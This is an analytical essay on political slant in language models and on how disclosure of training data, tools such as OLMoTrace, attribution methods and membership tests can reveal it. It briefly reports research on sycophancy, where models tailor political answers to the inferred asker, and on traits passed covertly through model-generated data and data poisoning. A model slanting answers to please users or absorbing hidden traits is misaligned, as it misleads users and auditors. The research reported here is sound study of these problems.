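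If these conditions are right, an auditor would often learn more from the share of each language in the training data than from the names of websites. Suppose a provider reports that 0.1% of its text is in a language spoken almost entirely in country A, where the press is not free. Even without domain names, the auditor has good reason to ask the model about the border dispute in that language. The auditor could run the same test without the figure, but having it would save time when there are 100 languages to choose from.

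### Slant from post-training

A list of pretraining sources doesn't include the examples and ratings that developers use in later training. Several teams have measured how much this later training changes a model's politics by testing the model before and after it.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models the questions from a large American election survey and placed their answers on the same scale as those of human respondents. Before post-training, versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 mostly landed near people who favored neither party, though Llama was already well to the left on the 2022 questions, but not on those from 2024. After post-training, all three were close to people who called themselves strong Democrats. On the 2022 questions, strong Democrats averaged −3.06 and the three models about −2.75.

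*Only a Little to the Left* (2025) reports the same kind of shift, from near the center before post-training to clearly further left after it. The researchers could not push the finished models to the other side of the spectrum by adding text to the prompt.

These results suggest that post-training creates most of the slant, but the measurements from before post-training are unreliable. Many of a model's answers at that stage are unusable or inconsistent, and inconsistent answers tend to average out near the center, whatever the model has learned. The study with the survey questions excluded the model Mistral Nemo because its choices before post-training depended entirely on the order of the options.

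*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) addresses part of this problem by first showing the model some answered questions. Across the seven questions examined, post-training had a small or moderate effect in most cases, but on a few questions it reversed the model's position. For example, two versions of Llama 3.1 went from tending to answer yes to tending to answer no on a question about stay-at-home parenting.

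Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3 leaned in the same direction before and after post-training, but more strongly after. Post-training may therefore partly bring out a leaning that the model already had. It can also add to that leaning. The examples in Olmo 3's first post-training step included six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, compared with fewer than two in the pretraining data. Qwen 2.5 went from near neutrality on China to a strong preference during post-training, which is hard to explain as a small adjustment. The effect of post-training seems to vary too much between models and topics for an auditor to assume either that it matters little or that it explains everything.

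The post-training data for Olmo 3 is public, but its documents don't come with web addresses, because much of it consists of example conversations. An auditor therefore couldn't judge its slant from a list of websites and would have to read or classify the examples.

Describing the people who rated the answers would not be enough either. Developers often use their ratings to train a reward model, which learns to predict which answers people prefer and then scores millions of new answers. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on the same ratings, some starting from Llama and some from Gemma, Google's open model. Those based on Llama consistently preferred language about agency (roughly, ambition and competence), and those based on Gemma preferred language about communion (warmth and connection to others). They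 traced the difference to the models' pretraining. Two providers could therefore hire the same raters, give them the same rules and still end up with different values in their models, though the study did not test political slant.

### Instructions and text from other models

Developers can also change a chatbot's politics without training it. In May 2025, xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software, which it called unauthorized, had steered the chatbot toward a political topic, racial politics in South Africa. Waight and colleagues mention the case as an example of direct control by a developer, along with Google's decision to suspend Gemini's images of people after users publicized historically inaccurate ones.

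Even a complete list of Grok's training sources would not have explained the change in its answers, because the list would have been equally accurate before and after. When a model's answers on one topic change overnight, an auditor should suspect its instructions, the pages it retrieves or a new version, since the old version's training data can't have changed.

Model-generated data can pass on a trait without mentioning it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes 2025 experiments in which Cloud and colleagues told one model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers, which contained no reference to cats. When they asked the second model about its favorite animal, it sometimes chose cats. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. They found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and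 also in a small version of Qwen 2.5. Another team found it in a small Gemma model.

Researchers still disagree about how general this effect is. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, the same shortcut that Waight and colleagues used to train Llama 2. If that is right, the effect may not occur when a provider trains a whole model. Also, the experiments described here concerned a liking for an animal, and a political leaning might not transfer the same way.

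If political slant can spread this way, even reading every line of the training data won't reveal it, because the data would be numbers that look harmless. An auditor would then learn more from the name of the model that generated the numbers, which the EU asks for in its summary, than from the numbers themselves.

### What audits find without any sources

Auditors have found most of the known political slant in AI models by asking the models questions. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat, an online tool that compares a person's views with the positions of German parties. They gave its questions to popular language models and compared the results with the parties' answers for the recent federal election. The models agreed most with left-leaning parties, and the larger models did so more strongly. The language of the questions also affected the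 results.

A list of sources can't account for any effect of model size on slant. A small and a large model trained on the same data would have identical lists, but their slant may differ. The evidence on size is mixed, however. *Only a Little to the Left* found that it made little difference among open models after post-training.

Output audits have a weakness too, because language models tend to adapt their answers to the person who seems to be asking, which researchers call sycophancy. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six leading models three sets of political questions, including 1,540 from Pew Research Center surveys, and changed only what the asker said about themselves. Across 30,990 answers, the models' apparent politics depended on the asker, so a standard questionnaire partly measures the model's inference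 about who would give it a political questionnaire.

A single score for a model's politics can therefore mislead people as badly as a vague list of sources. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend testing a model with a range of realistic users and reporting how its answers vary. A conservative and a progressive could get differently slanted answers from the same chatbot, and a published average would not show this.

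Audits can also narrow down the cause of a slant if the auditor changes one thing at a time.

| What the auditor compares | What a difference points to | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The same question in two languages | Training text in those languages, or post-training that differs between them | Access to the chatbot |
| The same question from different kinds of asker | Adaptation to the user | Access to the chatbot |
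| The same question on different days | New instructions, retrieved pages or a new version | Repeated tests |
| The model before and after post-training | Post-training | The earlier version, which is available mainly for open models |
| Versions trained with and without a source | That source | The text and the means to train a model |

The last comparison is the only one that requires the auditor to have a particular source in mind, and the only one that can prove a source caused a slant. Outsiders can make it only on open models, as Waight and colleagues did with Llama 2.

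## Models whose training data anyone can search

Waight and colleagues could look for Chinese state text in CulturaX because the dataset is public. A few developers also make all of their own models' training data public. An auditor of such a model can check a statement about its sources against the data and measure how much of the text about a border dispute, for example, came from one news agency.

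### What the open projects release

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has gone furthest with its Olmo models. *Dolma* (2024) describes its early corpus, three trillion tokens of English from web pages, scientific papers, code, public-domain books, social media and encyclopedias. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) presents a much fuller release, with the post-training data, the code and copies of the model saved at each stage. Ai2 publishes both the pool of text it collected and the mixture it trained on, in which some sources may appear more than once, so an auditor can calculate each source's real share of the training text. IBM's published figures do not allow this.

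| Project | What outsiders get | What the developer left out |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text, the 9-trillion-token pool behind it, and the post-training data | Sites that explicitly forbid collection, including paywalled ones |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | Training scripts and a public spreadsheet of decisions about the data | Paywalled sources, data with restrictive licenses, personal information, and pages whose owners opted out |
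| Common Corpus (Pleias) | About 2 trillion tokens in six collections | Text that Pleias could not legally republish |

These developers mostly don't train on text they would have to keep secret. Copyright is a major reason they leave text out. According to *Common Corpus* (2025), Pleias chose its data so that it could release the collection even in countries without fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Most of the collection is in the public domain, but *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) reports that some cultural heritage organizations are cautious about the project because they don't control how Pleias reuses material they digitized.

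The Swiss project pays particular attention to website owners who opt out through robots.txt, a file listing pages that crawlers should not visit. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the developers of the first Apertus models applied the files as they stood in January 2025 to web pages collected as far back as 2013, which removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) extends the practice to images and shows that the amount removed depends heavily on the exact rule. Keeping only images from sites in an existing robots.txt database would have discarded about 96% of one large dataset, while removing only those from sites known to object discarded about 2%.

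AI Accountability Lab gave the EU summaries from Pleias and the Swiss project its top grade for usefulness, but respecting copyright and opt-outs can slant the training data. If 80% of a developer's articles about the border dispute come from country A's state agency, which allows crawlers, and half of the rest come from newspapers that opt out, removing those newspapers raises the agency's share to 89%. Public-domain text may also favor official sources. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a similar collection, notes that US government documents are not subject to copyright, and one of Pleias's six collections consists of open government data. Because the data is public, researchers could measure how much these rules change a model's answers, but nobody appears to have done so.

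### Journalists and a list of 15.7 million websites

The *Washington Post* tried reading such data in 2023 to find out which websites were in C4, a dataset that Google had made by filtering one snapshot of Common Crawl. Google doesn't offer C4 for download, but Ai2 had re-created it and gave the reporters the 1,000 largest domains. Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources*, an account by two of the journalists, explains that they planned to sort these by hand until they found that the 1,000 sites supplied only 8% of the tokens.

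The reporters then got all 15.7 million domains from Ai2 and ranked them by number of tokens. They merged the mobile and foreign-language versions of each site and used categories from the analytics firm Similarweb for about 10 million domains. Many of the rest were no longer online. They also corrected categories by hand and checked offensive domain names before publishing a searchable database.

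A raw domain list was of little use to the *Post* until its staff added weights and categories. The 8% figure also shows how little a short list can cover. Under the EU's template, a small company whose web crawl was as broad as C4's could name 1,000 sites and leave more than nine tenths of its text unaccounted for. The *Post* also presented its findings as a guide to chatbots like ChatGPT, but OpenAI has not published its own list of sites, so readers could not know how closely it matched C4's.

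Later researchers have looked at more than website names. Ceron and colleagues could sort Olmo 3's documents by political leaning only because Ai2 had released them. According to Ai2, three researchers from Saarland University and the Canadian institute Mila used an Olmo model and Dolma to show that the difficulty of making a model forget a fact depends on how often the fact appears in the pretraining data. If the same holds for slanted claims, a provider would struggle most to remove the ones that a state agency had repeated most often.

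### Matching an answer to the training text

Reading 5.9 trillion tokens would take one person more than 30,000 years, so people need a tool to find the relevant documents. In April 2025 Ai2 added one, OLMoTrace, to the web page where anyone can chat with its models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool searches the 3.2 billion documents used to train OLMo 2, a model from the previous generation. The tool works in five steps after the model has answered.

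1. It finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data. It skips stretches that run across the end of a sentence, start or stop in the middle of a word, or lie inside a longer match.
2. It keeps the stretches least likely to occur by chance, judging by how common each of their tokens is in the data. It keeps one for every 20 tokens, or 23 for an answer of average length (458 tokens).
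3. For each stretch, it fetches up to ten passages that contain it. If there are more, it picks ten at random.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and combines passages that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by the words they share with the question and answer, giving rare words more weight, and highlights the best matches most brightly.

This takes about 4.5 seconds because Ai2 has sorted every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it. The longest match for any phrase is next to where the phrase would fall in that order, so a search can find it without reading all the data, much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

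*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a model writing a short biography of the singer Celine Dion. The matches in its training data included "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began" and part of a sentence about the Eurovision Song Contest. A reader could open the matching documents to check her birthplace. Liu and colleagues also suggest checking facts this way, using the date of the Space Needle in Seattle as an example, and note that seeing the original page helps because words can mislead out of context.

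OLMoTrace is less helpful when an answer consists of stock phrases. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking Olmo 3 for a short biography of himself. The model gave him the wrong employer and said he had founded a company that he had not. OLMoTrace then matched "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to a page about another man, and none of the documents it highlighted were about Willison. In the developers' test on 98 conversations, GPT-4o judged the top document to be on the right topic 63% of the time.

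Exact matching also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code in which the researchers had renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of seven tokens, but much worse on those longer than 15, because each new name broke up the match. A model can likewise repeat a source's slanted claim in different words. Some developers also train their models not to copy. Apertus skips about 2% of tokens when it learns from a text, so that it won't memorize whole passages. This protects authors, but probably leaves matching tools with fewer matches to find.

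### Why a match is not a cause

If an Olmo model writes that the disputed islands "have belonged to country A since ancient times", OLMoTrace might find the phrase in an article by the state agency, a travel blog and a newspaper article from the neighboring country that quotes it to refute it. The model may have learned the claim from any of these sources or from none of them. It may have learned more from hundreds of pages that say the same thing in other words, or from an example in post-training. Removing the newspaper article from the data might make the model more likely to repeat the claim.

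Matching an answer's words to the training data also misses slant caused by omission. If an answer is one-sided because it leaves out the neighbor's case, there is no text to search for.

Liu and colleagues state that nobody should read the documents as causes of an answer, or even as evidence for it. Ai2 has been less careful in its publicity. Willison quotes its announcement that users can see "not only what the model is doing, but why", and in a newsletter Ai2 (2025) promised "a new level of transparency and trust". GeekWire wrote that the updated tool would link a model's reasoning to the data that had influenced it. A user who believes these claims could take a highlighted sentence as confirmed when the tool has only found the same words in the training data.

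### Estimating what caused an answer

Training data attribution methods try to measure the causal effect of training data on a model's output. Nguyen and colleagues define a document's contribution as the change in the model's loss, a measure of how low a probability the model gives a text, after retraining without that document. Suppose a model says yes with 50% probability when asked whether the islands belong to country A, and a copy trained without one of the agency's articles says yes with 45% probability. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it rises from 0.69 to 0.80, and the article's score is 0.11.

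Hardly anyone can afford to retrain a large model to measure one article's effect. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that fully training their 32-billion-parameter model took 56 days on 1,024 processors, at a cost of about $2.75 million. Testing ten articles one at a time would cost ten times that, and each article's effect would probably be too small to distinguish from random variation between training runs.

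Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

influence of document on answer ≈ ∇L(answer)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(document)

Each ∇L is a list with one number for every weight, showing how the loss on that text would change if the weight changed. A document gets a high score if learning from it moves the weights in a direction that also makes the answer more probable. H describes how the effects of the weights depend on one another. For 32 billion weights it would have about 10²¹ entries, so researchers use rough approximations. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile and inaccurate on larger networks. Liu and colleagues consider influence functions unworkable for trillions of tokens, so they matched words instead.

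To test such methods, researchers need to know in advance which documents taught the model a given fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model further on documents they had written about invented facts, for example that a made-up function always returns the same value. The model could have learned these facts only from those documents, so the researchers checked how many of the documents each method found.

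When one document stated each fact, a method called TRAK found about 90% of those documents. When 50 documents stated each fact in different words, it found fewer than 10%. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%, and most of the others did badly in both cases. Plain word search often did better because the facts contained invented names that were easy to look up. Political claims rarely contain a unique name, and a state's message typically appears in many documents, as in the test where the methods failed.

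Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to two causes. Only a few tokens in a document carry the evidence, and the usual methods average them with all the others. These methods also give little weight to words that the model already predicts confidently. If the model gives the right word a probability of 99%, that word's contribution shrinks to one hundredth, even though it may be the fact in question. Correcting both problems raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, though the test used a small model and artificial facts.

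Different attribution methods also disagree. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 of them on seven models and found little agreement between those that use different kinds of information, such as shared words and the model's internal calculations. Two auditors using different methods could therefore trace the same answer to different documents.

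Attribution looks more promising for kinds of text than for single documents. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty's project on where Olmo 3 gets its ability to reason about people. They sampled 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion documents in its training data and calculated influence scores for 576 categories. Literature and other writing about personal life were unusually influential. After the researchers made the model unlearn the most influential literary documents, its score on a social reasoning test fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category.

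An auditor could use this design to test for slant, replacing the reasoning test with questions about the border dispute and the categories with news outlets. Nobody appears to have published such a study. The auditor would need the training data itself, because the calculations can't be done from a list of outlets.

Post-training data is much smaller than pretraining data, so it is practical for developers to remove suspect examples and train again. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that one stage of OLMo 2's post-training taught the model to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Removing the examples that Goodfire's method flagged and retraining significantly reduced the problem. Broad habits are probably harder to remove, because many examples may each contribute a little. The cause can also be a pattern that a person reading the examples one by one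 could easily miss. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that models pick up accidental patterns in post-training data, such as a link between the format of a question and its answer, and may then reject true facts when asked about them in that format. They built a tool that traces such failures to particular data.

### Do ordinary users look?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether using OLMoTrace or searching the model's training data helps people rely on its answers more appropriately. Liu and colleagues measured the tool's speed and the relevance of the documents it found, but did not report its effect on users' trust. Ai2 describes outside research on its data in detail but doesn't seem to have published how many visitors open the tool.

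The *Post*'s search function shows that some people will look up a domain if doing so is easy. Its makers added the function after finding their own personal websites in C4, and Willison (2023) used it to look up his blog, which ranked 106,649th and made up 0.0001% of the tokens. Neither case had much to do with deciding how far to trust a chatbot.

Nguyen and colleagues explained training data attribution to interviewees who had never used it. The chatbot users liked the idea of seeing examples related to their question. A doctor thought similar cases could help in deciding when to trust a prediction, but called a back-and-forth with the system "absolutely unrealistic" at work. One developer doubted that people would learn much from any single example in a large dataset. Highlighted matches may simply reassure people, as citations can.

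Organizations that choose software for others take open data into account. Nextcloud, a collaboration platform that the German federal government uses, gave Olmo 3 its best ethical rating, according to Ai2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud*. The rating requires public training data, open software and a model that customers can run themselves. Administrators can easily act on the rating, but for training data it only means that people can inspect it. A model trained entirely on country A's state news could earn the same rating if its developer published every article.

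### Small models and large ones

The open models are much less capable than the leading closed ones. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) compared its models with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, which were not OpenAI's best at the time. Olmo 3's strongest version roughly matches Qwen 3 32B, an open model of similar size. It solved 96% of the problems on a mathematics test, compared with 36% for Apertus 70B. Ai2 says its newest language models, from November 2026, are research tools with at most 2.7 billion parameters. Nathan Lambert of Ai2 argued in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that open models must compete on performance to survive. A Nextcloud engineer expected more customers to use AI if a model were fully open "and equally performant".

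Users who need a leading model for difficult work can't switch to Olmo just to get public training data, and they will learn little about the leading model by reading Olmo's sources.

The loss is smaller for auditors, who can take hypotheses from an open model but still have to test them on the closed one. Open Future argues that the large providers pretrain on much the same public web. If so, it is reasonable to check other models for a skew found in Olmo's training text. The skew may affect their answers to a different degree, since the evidence on the role of a model's size is mixed. Closed providers also use their own post-training data, some of which comes from models that outsiders can't inspect either.

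Closed providers could offer a similar tool. Liu and colleagues point out that theirs works for any model whose provider has the full training data. They ran it on machines without graphics processors, with 40 terabytes of disk space for the index. They also warn that it can expose copyrighted, personal or offensive text. That is a serious objection to showing whole passages, but a much weaker one to giving an auditor only a count, such as how many documents about the islands came from the state agency's website.

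## Which level of detail serves which purpose

An auditor who asks how many documents about the disputed islands came from the state agency needs more than a list of websites but less than the whole corpus. The useful level of detail depends on the reader and the task, and the most detailed level isn't always the most practical. The table compares the five levels, using the example of someone looking for slant on country A's border dispute.

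| Level of detail | Who can use it | What slant it could reveal | What it would miss | Cost to the provider | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category statement | Hardly anyone | None | The agency's articles, which are "publicly available" like everything else | A few hours of drafting | California postings, most entries in large providers' EU summaries |
| Named datasets | Auditors who can download the datasets | A tilt in a public dataset | Filtering, the provider's own crawl, licensed archives | Low, apart from lawsuits | EU form for large public datasets, transparency index for the top five |
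| Domain list | Auditors and journalists choosing what to test | One side's official outlets without the other's | The agency's text on other sites, each site's weight | Moderate: lawsuits, and a map for manipulators | EU form on paper, though no provider had complied by August 2026 |
| Composition by share | Auditors, and companies choosing a model for others | Heavy reliance on one language or kind of text | Slant inside a category | Moderate: counting, and revealing part of the recipe | Transparency index for languages and subjects, which IBM met in full |
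| Searchable corpus | Researchers with time and computing power | Any wording they think to look for | Instructions, retrieved pages, traits passed on through harmless-looking numbers | High: only text that the provider may republish | Olmo 3, but no law requires it |

Ordinary users don't appear in the second column. They could read a category statement in seconds but would learn nothing about slant from it, and few of them have the skills or time to use the more detailed levels.

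Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, made a similar comparison for aims such as privacy, copyright and data quality, and named the least disclosure each one needs. One of their aims, helping people judge whether a model's predictions hold for someone like them, is close to trust calibration. They think a description of the sources and of how the developer collected the data is enough. That is plausible for a patient who learns that a skin cancer program was trained only on photographs of light skin. It is much less plausible for the border dispute, because such a description doesn't show which answers favor one side.

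To check whether data represents a population, Shen and colleagues would require a large random sample or the full dataset, which is more than current rules generally call for. They add that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, since developers can give some examples extra weight during training.

### A test for meaningful disclosure

One can tell whether a disclosure entry is useful or just for show by asking whether a particular reader could act differently after reading it, and whether somebody could notice if it were false or empty.

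The right level of detail depends on which decision it would help a reader make and whether that reader can check it. The reader has to be specific, such as an auditor with time for 200 test questions or a ministry choosing between two chatbots, because almost any fact might interest somebody. The first consideration follows from the finding of Fung and colleagues that disclosure works when it helps with a decision people already face, and the second from O'Neill's argument that people can place trust well only if they can check a claim.

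American nutrition labels show that disclosures can be inaccurate when few people check them. According to Shen and colleagues, the Food and Drug Administration sampled products in 1994 and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency nevertheless stopped random sampling, and it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. Nobody outside a company can measure the mixture of training data behind a closed model the way a laboratory can measure the vitamins in food.

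The entry "publicly available information from the internet" would be true of almost any large language model, so it can't help anyone choose between models or decide what to test, and nobody could use it to catch a provider in a lie. AI Accountability Lab found a related problem in a Microsoft summary, which stated that the company "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content, a claim that is true whether or not Microsoft used them.

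"Common Crawl" without a snapshot date is slightly more useful, because an auditor learns which archive to search. Suppose fighting broke out on the border in March 2024 and country A's agency published 5,000 articles about it that year. Snapshots up to 2023 would contain none of them, while snapshots up to 2025 could contain most. An auditor who knew the date would know whether questions about the fighting could reveal anything about the archive's influence on the model. The auditor could also use the date to check the entry. If the provider reports no data from after 2023 but the model reproduces a page from 2025, the summary is wrong or incomplete.

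A list of domains that omits each one's share of the training data helps users with only one task, choosing what to test, and only when it includes a suspicious source. An outlet's absence from the list is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on its content, because most of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state media were on other sites.

Site owners could notice some omissions. If an owner's server logs show that the provider's crawler fetched two million pages, the owner would expect to find the site on the list, although the EU's cutoff might legitimately exclude it. Padding the list is harder to catch. Shen and colleagues describe how more American foods listed sesame after labels had to declare it, because companies risk little by listing too much. A provider could similarly hide ten important sites among 100,000 names without listing any false ones.

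A breakdown of the training data by language, topic and training stage would help an auditor most. These figures are invented examples of what a provider might publish, each a percentage of all the tokens in its row.

| Part of the training data | Language of country A | Language of its neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, all subjects | 0.30% | 0.05% |
| Pretraining, news and politics | 0.90% | 0.03% |
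| Post-training | 2.0% | None |

The training data contains 6 times as much text in Country A's language as in its neighbor's, and 30 times as much in news and politics. The post-training data contains none in the neighbor's language. An auditor would start by testing the model on political questions in both languages, and a ministry in the neighboring country might look for another model.

These figures do worse on the second question, because outsiders would notice only gross errors, such as fluent answers in a language that the provider reports as absent. Shares can also be accurate but misleading, as IBM's figure for news could be, so a provider would have to count the tokens the model was trained on, after filtering and including repeats.

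Few developers publish such shares. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the pretraining documents of 41 open models or model families against 24 of the transparency index's indicators. Only two met the requirement for language shares, and only three met the one for subject shares. Yet a company as large as Meta was able to publish shares by source. Its report on the first Llama model named the data sources and gave the sampling proportion for each. Meta's later reports contain only broader descriptions or shares for whole categories.

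### Proposals for finer disclosure

The most developed alternative to the EU's form is Open Future and Mozilla's *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content* (Warso, Gahntz and Keller, 2024). Under it, providers would report every dataset's name, size, owner, languages and dates, and its percentage of the total. The invented provider with 8 trillion tokens could leave the state agency's archive unnamed under the official form, but under the blueprint it would have to name the archive, report its 1.5% share of the data, and identify the sources of the licensed newspapers.

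The blueprint's domain list covers the "top 5 percent or 100 000 domains" for each modality. For a text crawl of one million sites, it would contain no more domains than the official top 10%. It improves on the official list by weighting the domains, so an auditor could tell a major source from a minor one.

Warso and colleagues also ask providers to explain how filtering may have changed the data, and to describe how they recruited crowdworkers and what task they assigned. The main gap is that providers would not have to report who supplied the text on a particular topic, though they would estimate the proportions of languages and regions where feasible.

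Domain lists also don't show who wrote a text. A provider could add that information by searching its training data for the agency's wording, as Waight and colleagues did with CulturaX, and publishing the number of matches. It might find that 40,000 documents about the dispute came from the agency's own site and another 300,000 on other sites repeated its wording.

Such a label would miss paraphrases and translations, and it would cover only institutions that somebody had chosen to look for. That choice is political, since a search for Chinese and Russian agencies but no Western broadcasters would itself be slanted. An outside body should probably pick the reference texts by a fixed rule, such as including text from every national news agency.

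Lookup on request lets outsiders ask whether a model was trained on a particular source. The European Commission recommends it for unlisted websites, but only as a voluntary measure and mainly for copyright owners. Shen and colleagues consider it the minimum people need to confirm that a model learned from their data, and they found no policy that requires it. A yes or no does little to help users judge a model's slant, because the answer for a national news agency would be yes for nearly every large model. A count by subject would be far more useful.

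A lookup that lets users check whether a source is in the training data would need to define what counts as a match and guard against abuse. A US court has allowed data owners to inspect training data in a case against OpenAI, and Shen and colleagues warn that an inspector who searches for exact strings would miss paraphrased or translated copies. A competitor could also submit a million domain names and rebuild the provider's whole list, though a limit on the number of requests would make that harder.

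Machine-readable records would make disclosures easier to compare, but they wouldn't add details that providers left out. The clearest difference in Maynard's side-by-side dataset of EU summaries is that Google, Meta and OpenAI report images, audio and video, while the open laboratories report only text.

An online form would help with tracking changes over time. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases and found 38 cases in which the newer model no longer met a requirement and 28 in which it met one that its predecessor hadn't. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 both scored 17 out of 24, although each met three requirements that the other didn't. Islam and Zaman want developers to state which parts of their earlier documentation still apply. The European Commission intends to offer its template as an online form, which could carry each field forward and mark it as changed or unchanged.

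Confidential access would give regulators and vetted researchers most of the benefits of a searchable corpus without making the text public. An approved researcher could work on the provider's premises, count the documents about the border dispute and publish only the result, for example that 62% repeated the agency's wording. Shen and colleagues associate this kind of partial access with the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. None of the 41 entries that Islam and Zaman examined met the index's requirement for outside access to the data.

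The public would then have to trust the people with access, which brings back O'Neill's problem of who checks the checkers. It would help if several independent teams had access and the provider could not stop them from publishing, because unpublished findings don't help users.

### Checking whether a disclosure is true

Shen and colleagues divide verification into two problems, checking whether the provider used the data it listed and checking whether it listed all the data it used. Outsiders have partial methods for the first, but the second is much harder because they must start by guessing what is missing.

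Memorization tests are the simplest method. An auditor can ask a model to complete a phrase, as Waight and colleagues did, or to pick out an original text from altered copies. In *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026), researchers used the second approach on texts that users had posted online, changing a few words in each copy. Their estimates of how much each model had memorized ranged from 57.3% to 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 10.5% to 15.0% for Llama 3.3 70B, and were zero for Qwen3-32B. They treat these figures as a preliminary indication of what each model was trained on.

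An auditor could run the same quiz on the agency's articles, but a score of zero would not prove that the provider didn't train on them, since models don't retain most of their training text and some developers train them not to copy it. A high score isn't conclusive either, because a stronger model may be better at recognizing natural wording. Shen and colleagues also cite research in which models reproduced passages that were not in their training data, apparently by joining fragments.

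Membership inference relies on a subtler sign of training. A model usually has a lower loss, meaning that it predicts the text better, on documents it has trained on. Suppose its average loss is 2.1 on 1,000 of the agency's articles from before the model's release and 2.6 on 1,000 from afterwards. This suggests that the model trained on the older articles but doesn't prove it, because new articles describe new events and would be harder to predict anyway. The test also needs the probabilities behind the model's answers, which a closed provider can withhold. And it can't confirm a domain list, because the loss would be just as low if the model had trained on a copy of the article from a travel blog instead of the agency's site.

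Website owners can also plant evidence by putting a unique invented sentence, known as a canary, on their pages and later testing whether a new model has memorized it. Shen and colleagues consider this stronger evidence than after-the-fact tests, provided that the canary survives filtering and the model retains it well enough to detect. The method works only for models trained after the canary was planted.

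Other tests check whether one model derives from another, which matters because a derived model may inherit the original's slant. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents statistical tests that a developer can run with its own training data. To let outsiders verify the results, the paper suggests that the developer disclose only part of the training record, such as the order in which its model was trained on Wikipedia articles. The tests need either a lot of output from the suspect model or the retraining of several other models.

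In theory, a provider could use cryptography to prove what data it trained on without revealing any text. Before training, it would publish a short code calculated from the dataset, which would change if anyone altered a single character. After training, it would publish a mathematical proof that every step had used only data matching the code. To support a claim about how much of the data came from one source, it would need a further proof, for example that 1.5% of the dataset's tokens came from the agency. Exact matching is a weakness here too, because a copy of an article with one changed comma counts as a different text.

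Current methods can't prove a developer's claim about what data a commercial model was trained on. The *zkLLMPoT* system (2026) lets a developer prove how well a model scores on a stated training objective, using test sequences that the auditor picks, without revealing the weights or the data. The paper cautions that this certificate does not otherwise guarantee where the model came from.

For now, people with inside knowledge are probably the best check on a false entry. Shen and colleagues expect that some complaints will have to come from data workers and vendors who know a statement is wrong. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. A provider that knows its own engineers could contradict its summary has a reason to be accurate.

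### Providers' objections

Providers have good reason to keep some details private as trade secrets, especially filters, post-training data and exact proportions, because a competitor could copy for free what a provider had spent heavily to find out. The case for secrecy is weaker for rounded shares by language and topic. Learning that about 0.3% of the text was in country A's language, for example, would help a competitor little but an auditor a lot. Providers could give the exact figures to a regulator in confidence.

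Open Future suggests that providers may have held back their EU summaries because each was waiting for another to publish the first complete one. If so, part of the disadvantage of publishing comes from going first, and that part would disappear if regulators enforced a rule against all providers at once.

Lawsuits are a more immediate worry. Shen and colleagues point out that an honest list of sources can give copyright owners the evidence they need to sue, while ignoring California's law risks a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. A company might rationally choose the penalty. It is hard to sympathize with a provider that hides infringement, but courts are still deciding what counts as infringement, and even an innocent company may face expensive suits. Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by separating disclosure meant for users from disclosure meant for copyright owners. The shares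 of training data in each language and on each topic don't identify particular works, so providers could publish them with little legal risk even while they dispute how many websites they should name.

Graf and colleagues showed that data poisoning, the risk Google cited, is a real danger. But manipulators hardly need a list to think of Wikipedia or Reddit, and the Chinese state's wording spread through CulturaX without one. Providers could leave out small sites, where planted text would be hardest to notice, or publish their names after a delay. Publishing each language's share of the data also carries some risk, because an attacker could learn from a very low figure which language a few thousand articles could dominate. However, anyone can guess most of those languages from how much web text exists in each, and auditors need the same figure to defend against the attack.

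The cost of disclosure is hardest on small firms, and Shen and colleagues warn against rules that burden them without changing what large companies do. So far, small developers have mostly earned better grades from the AI Accountability Lab than large laboratories have, perhaps partly because many rely on public datasets. Pandit and Gahntz conclude that well-funded laboratories should be able to do as well.

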